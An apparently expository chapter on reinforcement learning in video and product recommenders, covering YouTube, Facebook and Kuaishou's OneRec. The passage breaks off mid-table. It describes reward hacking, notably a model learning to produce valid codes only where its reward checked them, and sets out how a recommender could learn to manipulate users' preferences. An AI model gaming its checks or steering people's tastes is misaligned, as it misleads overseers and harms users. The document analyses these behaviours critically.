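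A second simulation had one video with a reward of 10, one with 9 and eight with 1, and a page with room for two. The ordinary correction put nearly all the probability on the best video, so it no longer distinguished the runner-up from the other eight. The top-K correction split the probability between the best two, at roughly 0.6 and 0.4 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). At those probabilities, two draws would include the runner-up 64 per cent of the time.

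The derivation assumes that a viewer responds to at most one video on the page and that a video's return doesn't depend on its neighbours. Ten clips of the same goal would violate the second assumption. Any one of them might be a good recommendation, but the method doesn't penalise showing all ten.

### Exploration and the live tests

Importance weights can only reweight responses in the logs, so a recommender also needs to try videos whose responses haven't been logged. Picking at random from all of YouTube would show people unsuitable videos. Chen and colleagues instead retrieved a pool of the most probable videos, many more than would fit on the page. They always showed the top few and filled the remaining places by drawing from the rest of the pool according to the videos' probabilities.

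The team's first live test only added randomness to what a small group of viewers saw, and viewing time didn't change significantly. A follow-up tested whether the resulting data was useful for training. The team split users into groups of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, and only the last group got recommendations with random draws. One model trained on data from the first two groups and a second on data from the first and third, so both had equal amounts. The second model raised viewing time by 0.07 per cent, which is a small gain, but only 5 per cent of users had received random draws.

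| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory training data | Equal amount of ordinary data | +0.07% | not given |
| Importance weight | Weighting by reward alone | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Importance weight alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | not given |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | not given |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | not given |

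The gains in the first three rows don't add up to a total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that each improved system became the control for the next test.

The importance weight changed the recommendations far more than it changed how long people watched. The share of the generator's picks from outside the old model's top-ranked videos nearly tripled. People also viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that they were "getting more enjoyment", though they could also have got through more videos in the same time by giving up on them sooner. The top-K correction then increased viewing time and slightly reduced the number of videos viewed, which the team also counted as an improvement.

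"Long-term" reward in these experiments meant reward over the next 4 to 10 hours. The New Statesman quoted Chen telling a conference that the system could "lead the users towards a different state", a remark the New York Times had used in a feature on radicalisation. However, the experiments measured viewing, not opinions.

### SlateQ and competition within the page

The top-K correction ignores competition between videos on the same page. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced SlateQ to account for it. A slate is the set of items a recommender shows at one time. A thousand candidate videos can form about 2.6 × 10²³ slates of ten, so no system could learn a separate Q-value for each slate.

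Two assumptions make the problem manageable:

- The viewer picks one item from the slate, or nothing.
- The reward and the viewer's next situation depend only on the item picked, and not on what else was on the slate.

The value of slate A is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of what comes next. By the first assumption, both parts are averages over the possible picks. By the second, the outcome of each pick is the same whatever slate it came from. Each item i therefore has a value of its own, Q(s, i), which is the return to expect once the viewer has picked it, and the slate's value is

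Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A)·Q(s, i)

where the sum runs over the items in A, with picking nothing as one of the options. The system now needs one value per video and a model of how people choose. YouTube already predicted clicks, and SlateQ used those predictions to measure each video's appeal. The chance of a pick is the item's appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on the slate.

An example from Ie and colleagues shows why competition between videos matters. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. Video a has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, and videos b and c each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. A slate of a and b is worth (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.65, while a slate of b and c is worth (1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The second slate is better because a, the most clickable video, takes clicks away from videos worth more. Sorting by appeal times value would rank a first and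 so would not find this slate. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the best slate exactly, although the live system used the simpler sort.

SlateQ learns the item values by temporal-difference learning, the usual update for value-based methods:

Q(s, i) ← (1 − η)·Q(s, i) + η·[r + γ·Σ P(j|s′, A′)·Q(s′, j)]

Here η is the step size, r is the reward from the item just watched, and A′ is the slate on the viewer's next visit, in situation s′. Suppose a viewer watches a video for 6 minutes and, from the next slate, has a 50 per cent chance of picking an item worth 10, a 30 per cent chance of picking one worth 4, and a 20 per cent chance of picking nothing. The expected value of that slate is 6.2. With γ = 0.9 the target is 6 + 5.58 = 11.58, and with η = 0.1 an old estimate of 10 rises to about 10.16.

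The live version estimated the value of the policy that had produced the data, so it didn't need importance weights. It improved over repeated rounds in which the ranker favoured videos with high estimates, viewers' responses went into the logs, and the next round of training evaluated the changed policy.

Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated viewers whose limited time ran down more slowly when they watched good videos. A recommender that counted only immediate engagement scored 166.3 per session, against 159.2 for random slates. The version of SlateQ that later went live scored 168.4, and the best version 174.6. In another run, ordinary Q-learning with a separate value for each of 1,140 slates scored 164.2, against 170.7 for SlateQ, and took about six times as long to train. Planning was bound to have some advantage here, because good videos extended the session. In a more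 demanding test, the viewers departed from SlateQ's choice model by reading down the slate instead of comparing everything on it. SlateQ still beat the short-sighted recommender, 166.8 to 163.6.

The live test on YouTube lasted three weeks and covered a small fraction of users. The control was the production ranker, which predicted immediate engagement. SlateQ used the same inputs and network structure but estimated engagement over time instead. Users in the SlateQ group had sessions with more engagement time, a consistent and statistically significant difference. Ie and colleagues chart the difference over the course of the test but give no overall figure. Because only the prediction changed, the result is good evidence that planning ahead raised engagement, which was the quantity SlateQ learned to increase. The researchers did not ask viewers whether they preferred these sessions.

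### Where the methods break

Importance weights are accurate only if the estimate of β is accurate. If the old system showed a video with probability 0.004 and the model estimates 0.001, every logged showing counts four times as much as it should. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, when they trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions. The logged sessions had an average return of 0.59. Importance weighting gave an estimated return of 1.47 for the new policy and 1.31 even for a plain supervised model. The researchers attribute these high estimates to the capping of the weights and the imperfect estimate of β. They trust a "doubly robust" estimate more, which combines the weights with a model of how listeners respond and is accurate if either part is accurate.

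They also tested Chen and colleagues' shortcut of keeping only the current item's ratio.

| Training method | Doubly robust estimate of return |
|---|---|
| Supervised, predicting the next track | 0.6046 |
| Supervised, using only tracks people liked or finished | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE without importance weights | 0.6130 |
| REINFORCE with one ratio | 0.6250 |
| REINFORCE with up to ten ratios | 0.6306 |
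| REINFORCE with up to fifteen ratios | 0.6295 |

Without the weights, REINFORCE did worse than the better of the two supervised models. The shortcut of using one ratio gave about two-thirds of the improvement that using ten did. The differences are small, and all are estimates from logs, with no live test. The best cap on the weights was 0.5, compared with about 20 at YouTube, so a company can't safely copy the cap from another system.

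Reweighting cannot help with a video that the old system never showed, because the log contains no responses to it. A neural network will still estimate the video's value from videos it represents similarly, and that estimate may be far too high. A learner that chooses videos with high estimates will then favour the overestimated ones.

Both YouTube methods also assume that people choose one item at a time. Ie and colleagues argue that this suits YouTube, where returning to the page after a video counts as a new decision. It suits a feed less well if people like several posts as they scroll. Ie and colleagues propose an adjustment for multiple choices, but it treats those choices as independent. Their second assumption, that only the chosen item affects the user, also fails if someone becomes curious about a subject after seeing a thumbnail they don't click.

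The horizons were short as well. Chen and colleagues summed reward over hours. SlateQ tracked engagement across visits for a limited number of days and discounted later engagement by elapsed time. If a feed wore somebody out over six months, most of that harm would fall outside both returns.

### What exploration is worth

Chen and colleagues' small gain of 0.07 per cent understates the value of exploration, because an ordinary A/B test misses much of it. When exploration uncovers a good new video, the control group can watch it too, because both groups draw on the same catalogue. Meanwhile, the exploring group is the one shown the new videos that turn out to be bad.

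*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. In the experiment, on a short-video platform with billions of users, each group could see only its own share of the catalogue. That share was proportional to the group's size, so 5 per cent of users, for example, would explore 5 per cent of the videos. The treatment group's feed reserved some slots for new or little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it had to compete normally.

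The researchers then counted the videos that went on to succeed without help. In the treatment group, 119 per cent more videos passed 100 further positive responses within a week. Over three months, 48 per cent more passed 10,000 and 54 per cent more passed 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as minor successes. Part of the growing gap came from uploaders, who produced more successful videos when the system recommended new work.

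To test whether viewers benefit, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from one group for four weeks and counted the daily users that a survey-based model predicted were satisfied. They conclude that a larger pool of discoverable videos improves the long-term experience. This is a reasonable inference, but the test measured the effect of shrinking the pool, not enlarging it.

### Facebook's Horizon and later systems

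Facebook applied reinforcement learning to a much smaller choice, whether to send someone a notification. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the platform the company used for this and other decisions. The notification system has only two actions, send and drop, so it can learn a Q-value for each. It received a reward when people interacted with notifications or were active on Facebook, and a penalty for each notification sent.

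The system sent a notification only if Q(send) exceeded Q(drop) by a large enough margin. Facebook's previous system predicted clicks instead. Somebody about to open the app anyway may well click on a notification, but sending it gains little, because the value of dropping it is almost as high. Facebook adjusted the margin automatically to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to that of the old system.

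Horizon also avoided one of YouTube's difficulties by logging the probability of each action when it acted. Its first policy still had to learn from the older system's data, and at the start of an A/B test it performed no better than that system. It began to outperform the older system as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to fewer badly wrong estimates for actions missing from the data, although the extra days of training may also have helped. They report a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions", and Facebook replaced the supervised system for certain types of notification. For people who manage Facebook pages, a similar policy raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of use without reducing the quality of notifications, whereas earlier supervised models had always worsened one when they improved the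 other.

Public accounts of later use are less complete. Members of both YouTube teams worked together on *Off-Policy Actor-critic for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Actor-critic methods train a policy alongside an estimate of its value. *RecoMind* (2025) reports significant engagement gains from a live test on a video streaming platform, but calls the move from supervised to reinforcement learning "costly, risky, and resource-intensive". To address this, it starts from the existing production model and trains in a simulated environment.

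Some companies use reinforcement learning for a narrower task. *xMTF* (2025) describes a video platform where supervised models still predict likes, comments, viewing time and other responses, and reinforcement learning trains the network that merges those predictions into one score. The network updates after each session, and the platform judges it by daily watch time. Newer recommenders that learn from their own current output have less need for importance weights. But according to Matveev and colleagues, deployed examples such as OneRec in practice learn to agree with the company's ranking model rather than directly maximising long-term reward.

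## Reinforcement learning in recommenders that generate the next video

Kuaishou has built a recommender, OneRec, that works much like a language model. It generates a short code one symbol at a time, and each valid code stands for a video. YouTube's system instead narrowed down millions of videos in stages. Kuaishou's short-video app and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* described the model in June 2025, when it handled about a quarter of requests on the two apps, and the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* described a successor that August. Both reports include live results for rewards that had unwelcome effects, which companies seldom publish.

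### How the model writes a recommendation

Kuaishou has billions of videos, far too many for a model to have a separate symbol for each. OneRec instead gives each video a code of three tokens, running from coarse to fine. A network turns the video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five frames into a list of numbers. Videos that attract the same people get similar lists. A clustering program sorts the lists into, say, 8,192 groups, and each video's group number is its first token. The program then subtracts the group's centre from each list, clusters the remainders to get the second token, and repeats the process for the third. With 8,192 values per token, there are about 550 billion possible codes, so most are unused.

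The model reads a summary of what a person has watched and gives each possible token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a video is the product of three of these:

π(video|user) = P(s₁)·P(s₂|s₁)·P(s₃|s₁, s₂)

If the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the model generates that video with probability 0.001, their product. A procedure called beam search produces a list of candidates by keeping the most probable partial codes at each step and extending them.

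Kuaishou first uses supervised learning to train OneRec to predict the videos in its logs, on about 18 billion examples a day. The old recommender chose most of those videos, so Kuaishou then uses reinforcement learning to help OneRec do more than imitate it. OneRec generates 512 videos for each of a random 1 per cent of users, a reward model scores them, and training makes OneRec more likely to generate those that score well. Supervised training continues at the same time to keep the model from changing too much.

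YouTube's system learned from real responses to videos that other policies had chosen. OneRec learns from its own choices, but nobody watches most of them, so it relies on predicted responses. Although the model generates three tokens in sequence, each reward concerns a single video and doesn't depend on what the person does afterwards. The task is therefore closer to a contextual bandit than to planning a session.

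### The preference score

The main reward is the preference score, or P-Score. Kuaishou trains a network to output a single number, p, and compares it with every recorded response to a video: whether the person clicked, watched for a long time, pressed like and so on. For each kind of response k, the label yₖ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The network learns by reducing this loss:

L = −Σ wₖ·[yₖ log p + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p)]

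The engineers prefer this to a weighted sum of separate predictions, which they consider less accurate and less personal. But setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p = Σ wₖ·P(k) / Σ wₖ

which is the same kind of weighted sum, rescaled. With a weight of 1 on long views and 3 on likes, a video with a 40 per cent chance of a long view and a 5 per cent chance of a like should get (0.40 + 0.15)/4, or about 0.14. One network may estimate this better than several predictions added together. The weights have only moved from the ranking formula into the loss, though, and the engineers still adjust them by hand.

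### Comparing videos within a group

To turn scores into updates, OneRec uses a version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics and which developers also use for driving models. It compares each video only with others that the model generated for the same user. If rᵢ is the score of video i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

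Four videos with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. For somebody who seldom likes anything, the scores might be 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, but the advantages would be the same. People who respond to everything therefore don't dominate the training, and the company doesn't need a second network to estimate how well a typical video would do. But an advantage only measures how a video compares with its group, so if all four videos are poor, training still makes the best of them more likely.

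The update multiplies each advantage by an importance weight like YouTube's, the ratio of the video's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Standard GRPO stops rewarding a good video once this ratio rises by a set amount, which limits each round of training. It has no matching limit for a bad video whose probability has risen, so a few such videos can cause enormous updates. OneRec caps the ratio for those videos too.

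### Predicted viewing as the only reward

Before using the P-Score, the team ran live tests with a simpler reward, the predicted probability that the person would view the video. For each request, the model generated 32, 128 or 512 candidates. The last three columns of the table show changes relative to Kuaishou's old recommender.

| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Predicted viewing | Watch time | Time in app | Videos viewed |
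|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 0.198 | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | 0.214 | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | 0.224 | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | 0.239 | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | 0.244 | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | 0.249 | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 32 candidates, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the gain in watch time and more than doubled the loss in videos viewed. Together, these changes imply that people spent about 14 per cent longer on each video, on average, than under the old system, compared with 6 per cent longer without reinforcement learning. Viewers may have preferred fewer, longer videos, but nobody surveyed them. The engineers saw the drop in videos viewed as a warning that this reward doesn't necessarily indicate good recommendations.

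The objective was largely responsible for the loss in videos viewed, as the rows without reinforcement learning show. In those rows, increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 512 raised the loss from 4 per cent to almost 16 per cent, with no change in training. This is most likely because the system picks the candidates with the highest predicted viewing, so a longer list also optimises the reward harder. At 512 candidates, adding reinforcement learning raised predicted viewing slightly further, but the gain in watch time fell from 6.32 to 5.88 per cent.

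Another test compared training on videos generated by the original supervised model with on-policy training, in which the current policy generated the videos. The reward model scored the videos in both cases. On-policy training raised predicted viewing by 5.6 per cent, from 0.226 to 0.239, but the gain in time in the app only rose from 1.51 to 1.56 per cent. The team attributed this small improvement to a poorly defined reward "leading to slight reward hacking". Watch time did rise by 0.8 of a percentage point, so the extra reward brought some benefit. *Correlated Proxies* requires a worse result than the base policy's for something to count as reward hacking, so this wouldn't qualify if time in the app were the true goal.

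Training on the P-Score removed the trade-off, at least on these measures. Compared with the same system without that reward, time in the main app rose by 0.26 per cent, watch time by 0.21 per cent and videos viewed by 0.17 per cent. All three also rose on Kuaishou Lite. The gains are much smaller than those in the table, partly because the comparison is with OneRec rather than the old recommender.

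In the main A/B test, on 5 per cent of traffic for a week, the trained model alone roughly matched the old system on time in the app (+0.01 per cent) and watch time (+0.07 per cent), but drew 2.0 per cent fewer likes and 2.9 per cent fewer follows. When the reward model also chose which candidates to show, time in the app rose by 0.54 per cent, likes by 2.4 per cent and follows by 3.2 per cent. Most of OneRec's advantage over the old system appeared only with this final selection. Even matching the old system was valuable to Kuaishou, because OneRec cost about a tenth as much to run.

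### Invalid codes and content farms

Reinforcement learning also made OneRec generate invalid codes, and soon fewer than half of the codes it generated belonged to a real video. This failure had little to do with how Kuaishou defined a good video. When training lowers one video's probability, the probability of other codes must rise, and most of the increase goes to whatever the model already ranks highest. Repeating this many times makes the remaining valid tokens about as improbable as the invalid ones.

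The engineers added a format reward. They picked five of 128 generated codes at random and gave each valid one an advantage of 1. They ignored the invalid ones because penalising them would have caused more squeezing. The share of valid codes rose to 95 per cent, and time spent in the app rose by 0.13 per cent.

They had also tried checking the five most probable codes instead of a random five. Those five were soon all valid, but the valid share of all 128 rose and then fell. The model seems to have learned to write valid codes only among the five that the reward checked. Random checks prevented this because any code might be checked.

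The third kind of reward serves the platform's own aims. Kuaishou has many content farms, accounts that post recut and recycled clips of uneven quality. Without a separate filter, OneRec showed more of their videos than the old recommender had. The engineers chose a maximum share for these videos and, whenever the feed exceeded it, multiplied their P-Scores by a number between 0 and 1. Their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and time in the app held steady.

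The team presents this as an advantage of reinforcement learning because one change to the reward replaces patches at several stages of a pipeline. But the fix depended on staff to notice a problem that the P-Score didn't measure, identify the farms and decide how much of their material to allow.

### Scoring videos by how long people really watched

OneRec-V2 removed the encoder that had read the viewing history, which cut computation by 94 per cent. It also based the reward on what people did with videos they had seen. The team changed the reward because generating and scoring extra videos took so much computation that OneRec could do it for only 1 per cent of users, and because a policy might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

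Raw play time favours long videos, so OneRec-V2 compares each video with others of similar length that the same person has watched. It sorts videos into buckets by duration, d:

bucket = ⌊log_c(d)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and c is a number that the engineers choose. With c = 2, one bucket covers 32 to 64 seconds, the next 64 to 128, and so on. The score is then a percentile:

q = (past videos in the bucket with the same or a shorter play time) / (all past videos in the bucket)

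Suppose somebody watches 35 seconds of a 40-second video and 60 seconds of a five-minute one. The first play time is at least as long as 17 of the person's last 20 in its bucket, so q = 0.85. The second is at least as long as only 3 of 10 in its own bucket, so q = 0.3. Ranking by raw play time would have favoured the longer video.

Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of +1, unless the person pressed "dislike". Disliked videos get −1, and all others get 0. This scheme doesn't penalize a video that someone abandons after two seconds without pressing "dislike", and it rewards one that someone watches to the end and regrets.

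Learning from videos that people have already seen raises the problem of logged data again. For videos that OneRec recommended, Kuaishou knows the probability with which the model generated them. It doesn't know this probability for videos from the old recommender. YouTube's engineers had estimated such probabilities, but Kuaishou's engineers set the ratio to 1. This is simple, but it doesn't correct for which videos the old system tended to recommend.

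It also left a source of instability, because even at a ratio of 1, the usual update divides by the video's current probability, π. If someone dislikes a video that the model would generate only once in a thousand times, the division multiplies the update by 1,000, although there is hardly any probability left to remove. The team replaced this update with gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO), which divides by at least 1 − π for disliked videos. In this example that is 0.999, so the division barely changes the size of the update.

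### Play time is also a proxy

The engineers write that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking". Their own A/B tests can be used to check this claim, and the table gives the results on the main app relative to the first OneRec. The first test compared two sources of viewing data, and the second compared rewards.

| Test and reward | Time in app | Watch time | Videos viewed | Likes | Comments |
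|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Play time, old recommender's videos only | +0.17% | +1.05% | −0.90% | −0.2% | −5.0% |
| 1. Play time, OneRec's videos included | +0.23% | +0.65% | +0.72% | +2.9% | +6.4% |
| 2. Reward model | +0.27% | +0.54% | +0.51% | +6.6% | +15.5% |
| 2. Play time, OneRec's videos included | +0.30% | +0.61% | +0.65% | +2.4% | +0.9% |
| 2. Both rewards | +0.28% | +0.12% | +0.65% | +7.0% | +8.8% |

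The claim is right about one kind of failure. When the reward is measured directly from viewers, the policy can't exploit a predictor's errors. But real play time still omits most of what people might want from a video. The first row shows a familiar pattern, in which watch time rose by 1 per cent while people viewed fewer videos and wrote 5 per cent fewer comments. On Kuaishou Lite, comments fell by 4.9 per cent.

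When training also included videos that OneRec had recommended, the losses became gains, although the reward formula stayed the same. The team attributes this to the model learning from its own output. Another possible explanation is that OneRec's reward model, which factors in likes and comments, had helped choose those videos. Training on the best-watched of them would then pass on some of that reward model's preferences.

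In the second test, time in the app differed by only 0.03 of a percentage point between the two rewards, below the 0.1 that Kuaishou treats as significant. Comments rose by 15.5 per cent with the reward model and by 0.9 per cent with play time as the reward. A company that measured only time in the app would miss this difference in behaviour. More comments aren't necessarily better, as Facebook found, so these figures don't show which feed people would prefer.

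Part of the gap in comments between the rewards may be variation from one test to the next. According to the team, the play-time system in the second test had the same set-up as the one in the first test that included OneRec's videos, yet comments rose by 6.4 per cent in one test and 0.9 per cent in the other. Still, a gap of more than 14 points between the rewards is unlikely to be all noise.

For the main launch test, Kuaishou used a larger model, a longer viewing history and the play-time reward alone. Over one week, time in the app rose by 0.47 per cent on the main app and 0.74 per cent on Kuaishou Lite, and a seven-day measure of retention rose slightly on both. But the new model was handling only about a quarter of the test group's requests. In a separate group, 1 per cent of traffic, it handled all of them:

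| Measure | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.41% | +0.96% |
| Likes | +15.0% | +12.8% |
| Comments | +29.2% | +17.0% |
| Views of new videos | −44.7% | −36.7% |
| Cluster density | +11.7% | +7.9% |

Cluster density presumably measures how alike the recommended videos are. The engineers acknowledge that the last two rows are "concerning". These rows compare the whole of OneRec-V2 with its predecessor, so the larger model or the longer history could be responsible, but the reward is also a plausible contributor. A reward model can score a video that nobody has seen, whereas play time exists only for videos the system has already shown, so new videos have little chance to accumulate any.

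The other measures in this test would not detect the harm from showing fewer new videos, because both groups drew on the same catalogue. Su and colleagues' design avoided this problem. If everyone had this feed, the supply of proven videos might slowly shrink.

### When reward and accuracy part ways

Live platforms have no agreed measure of a good recommendation to compare with the reward. Researchers using public data can at least check whether the model predicts what a person chose next. *MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system modelled on OneRec and trained on Amazon product reviews. The software blocks any token that doesn't lead to a product, so the model can't generate invalid codes.

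Kong and colleagues' best reward gave 1 for the right product and penalised wrong ones more heavily the higher the probability the model had assigned them. In another version, they replaced the penalties with scores from a conventional recommender trained on other customers' histories. Accuracy then declined during training while the reward kept rising. They suggest that this was reward hacking but did not test the explanation.

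The scoring model was probably also less accurate than the finished MiniOneRec. In their tests on industrial products, a conventional recommender of the same type included the right product in its top ten 10.9 per cent of the time, against 15.9 per cent for MiniOneRec. Matching a less accurate model's scores more closely is a poor way to improve accuracy. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) identifies the exploited component in its subtitle as "The Part That Does Not Depend on the User". General popularity would be one such component, since a policy could raise its score by recommending the same well-liked products to everyone.

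Companies have since reported milder versions of the same split. *GenRec* (2026) describes the system behind the homepage feed of JD, a Chinese online retailer. Before reinforcement learning, the system's top 50 candidates included the item the shopper wanted in 71.9 per cent of cases. When the engineers trained it with plain GRPO and left out a gate they had built into the reward, all three measures of reward rose but this hit rate fell to 69.8 per cent. The full method, which includes the gate and a supervised term to keep the model from changing too much, raised the reward further and increased the hit rate to 74.4 per cent.

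JD then ran a month-long live test with 10 per cent of traffic for each version. The supervised generator raised clicks by 8.5 per cent and transactions by 7.3 per cent. Adding reinforcement learning brought the gains to 9.5 and 8.7 per cent, so most of the improvement came before any reward training. JD has fully deployed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Raising the predicted reward did not always produce a measurable gain in engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports live tests of two versions of GRPO. The first, which added a supervised term, improved some reward scores offline, but in the live test three engagement measures changed by between −0.09 and +0.14 per cent, none significantly. The second limited updates to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, and it raised the same measures by 0.27 to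 0.43 per cent, all significantly. The two tests ran in different weeks, each against its own control, so they only suggest that the second version works better.

### Applying the reward while generating

If training on an imperfect reward damages the generator, a company can leave the generator alone and use the reward when it picks each token. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, describe such a system for Kuaishou's live streams. They look for token probabilities Q that earn a high expected reward without moving far from the generator's own probabilities P. The solution is

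Q(j) ∝ P(j)·exp(R(j)/β)

where R(j) is the estimated reward for token j and β sets how strongly the system holds to the generator. In practice, it ranks tokens by log P(j) + R(j)/β.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.5 and leads to streams with a 5 per cent chance of a click, while token B has a probability of 0.1 and leads to streams with a 30 per cent chance. The method uses the log-odds of a click as the reward, which gives −2.94 for A and −0.85 for B. At β = 1, B scores higher, with −3.15 against −3.64 for A. At β = 2, the generator's probabilities count for more, and A scores higher, with −2.17 against −2.73 for B. Engineers can therefore change the weight given to the reward, or the reward itself, without retraining the generator.

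On Kuaishou's data, Yang and colleagues found that training with GRPO raised the predicted click rate by 1.95 per cent and lowered the hit rate by 0.40 per cent. Guiding the generator by predicted clicks instead of using GRPO raised the predicted click rate by 3.23 per cent, with a similar loss in hit rate. Guiding it by a combination of clicks, long views, follows and gifts raised the hit rate by 1.09 per cent. On public data, accuracy was best at a moderate β and fell when the reward dominated, so this approach can also over-optimise a reward. In a two-week live test, the click-guided version increased clicks by 0.39 per cent and watch time by 0.69 per cent.

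### Groups with nothing to learn from

A strict reward, given only for the exact item a person chose, avoids some of these problems but leaves most groups without a success. Every score in those groups is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026), reviewing recent methods, describes the resulting signals as "weak, noisy, or poorly allocated".

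In *ReCast*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in OpenOneRec, a public version of the system. After 20,000 training steps, about 85 per cent of groups still had no correct item, and another 13 per cent had exactly one. Their method adds the correct item to each group that has none, then updates the model using only the best correct item and the wrong item whose code most resembles it. On an offline benchmark, this improved the accuracy of the first recommendation by 9 to 37 per cent and matched the original method with 4.1 per cent as many generated examples. For most groups, though, the correct item now comes from the log rather than the model's own search, so the method looks much like supervised learning.

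Keeping training stable has been a separate difficulty. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GBPO with GRPO and four other methods, all learning from a fixed scoring model. In all three runs on reviews from the games shop Steam, the other five methods' accuracy dropped sharply and training had to stop. GBPO avoided this collapse in every run, although its best accuracy was close to what the others had reached beforehand. The team, which includes Kuaishou engineers, stresses that steadier updates don't correct a badly specified reward and may still lead to reward hacking.

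They also tried training the generator to copy the scoring model's ranking without reinforcement learning. In single runs on three sets of Amazon reviews, copying and GBPO were each more accurate on six of the twelve measures.

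## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users

The systems described so far treat a person's tastes as something to discover. But what people watch can also change what they like, and a system that counts later rewards could gain from that. The argument has four steps:

1. Future reward depends on what users will like in the future, because people click and watch more when a feed suits them.
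2. Recommendations affect what people come to like.
3. Some tastes earn more reward than others. The service may have more videos to satisfy them, or the people who hold them may click more predictably.
4. A policy that maximises the return will therefore steer people towards those tastes whenever the later gain exceeds the cost of getting them there.

A recommender could learn to change its users without anyone at the company intending it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument widely known in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, where he suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He also wrote as though feeds were already changing people this way, which is a much bolder claim than the argument supports.

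Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter warned in *Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) that a feed trained by reinforcement learning could learn to manipulate people. They compared it to a bar owner who hands out free salted snacks. Customers buy more drinks without realising why they are thirsty. They argued that a learning system could find tricks like this by trial and error, much as a program playing an Atari boxing game had learned to trap its opponent in a corner.

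### The path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named the problem user tampering and defined it formally. They used a causal influence diagram, which represents a decision problem with arrows running from causes to effects. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that in a diagram with one decision, an incentive to control something is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a reward. "Incentive" here means that influencing the thing can change the reward, and doesn't imply that the system wants to influence it.

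In the diagram for a feed, the system makes a recommendation Aₜ using the state Sₜ, its record of past recommendations and clicks. The person's real interests, θₜ, need a separate circle because the record doesn't capture them. Suppose two students have clicked the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, and the other clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics.

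Two kinds of path connect a recommendation to a reward:

- Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ. The system recommends something the person already likes, and the person clicks.
- Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁. The recommendation changes the person's interests, and the changed interests lead to later clicks.

Designers want the system to use the first path. If changing someone's interests can raise the expected reward, the second path makes user tampering "learnable". To define when a trained system actually does this, Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine running the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on interests. If the resulting policy would recommend something different from the real system in any situation, the real system exploits user tampering. This broad definition would cover a music service that plays somebody unfamiliar jazz because they will probably grow to love it.

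Researchers had already proposed fixes for a related problem, reward tampering, in which a system changes the function that scores it. When a recommender tampers with a user, it changes the person, who is part of the environment, but the scoring function stays the same and a click earns the same reward as before. Several of the fixes also require that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender doesn't meet this requirement, because the hidden quantity is the person's interests, and the system can learn about them only through their effect on clicks.

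One fix that could carry over to recommenders is to model a person's preferences once, freeze the model, and reward the system for the engagement that the model predicts. The system would then get no reward for changing the person. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. Freezing the model also may not remove the incentive to influence users. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that a model trained to predict clicks from past data also reflects how people reacted to earlier recommendations, so a system trained on it may still adapt to how people can be influenced.

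### Five simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper. Their simulated service recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.999, so later clicks count almost fully. The system sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the person clicked. Each training episode uses one of five users, with these starting chances of clicking:

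| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
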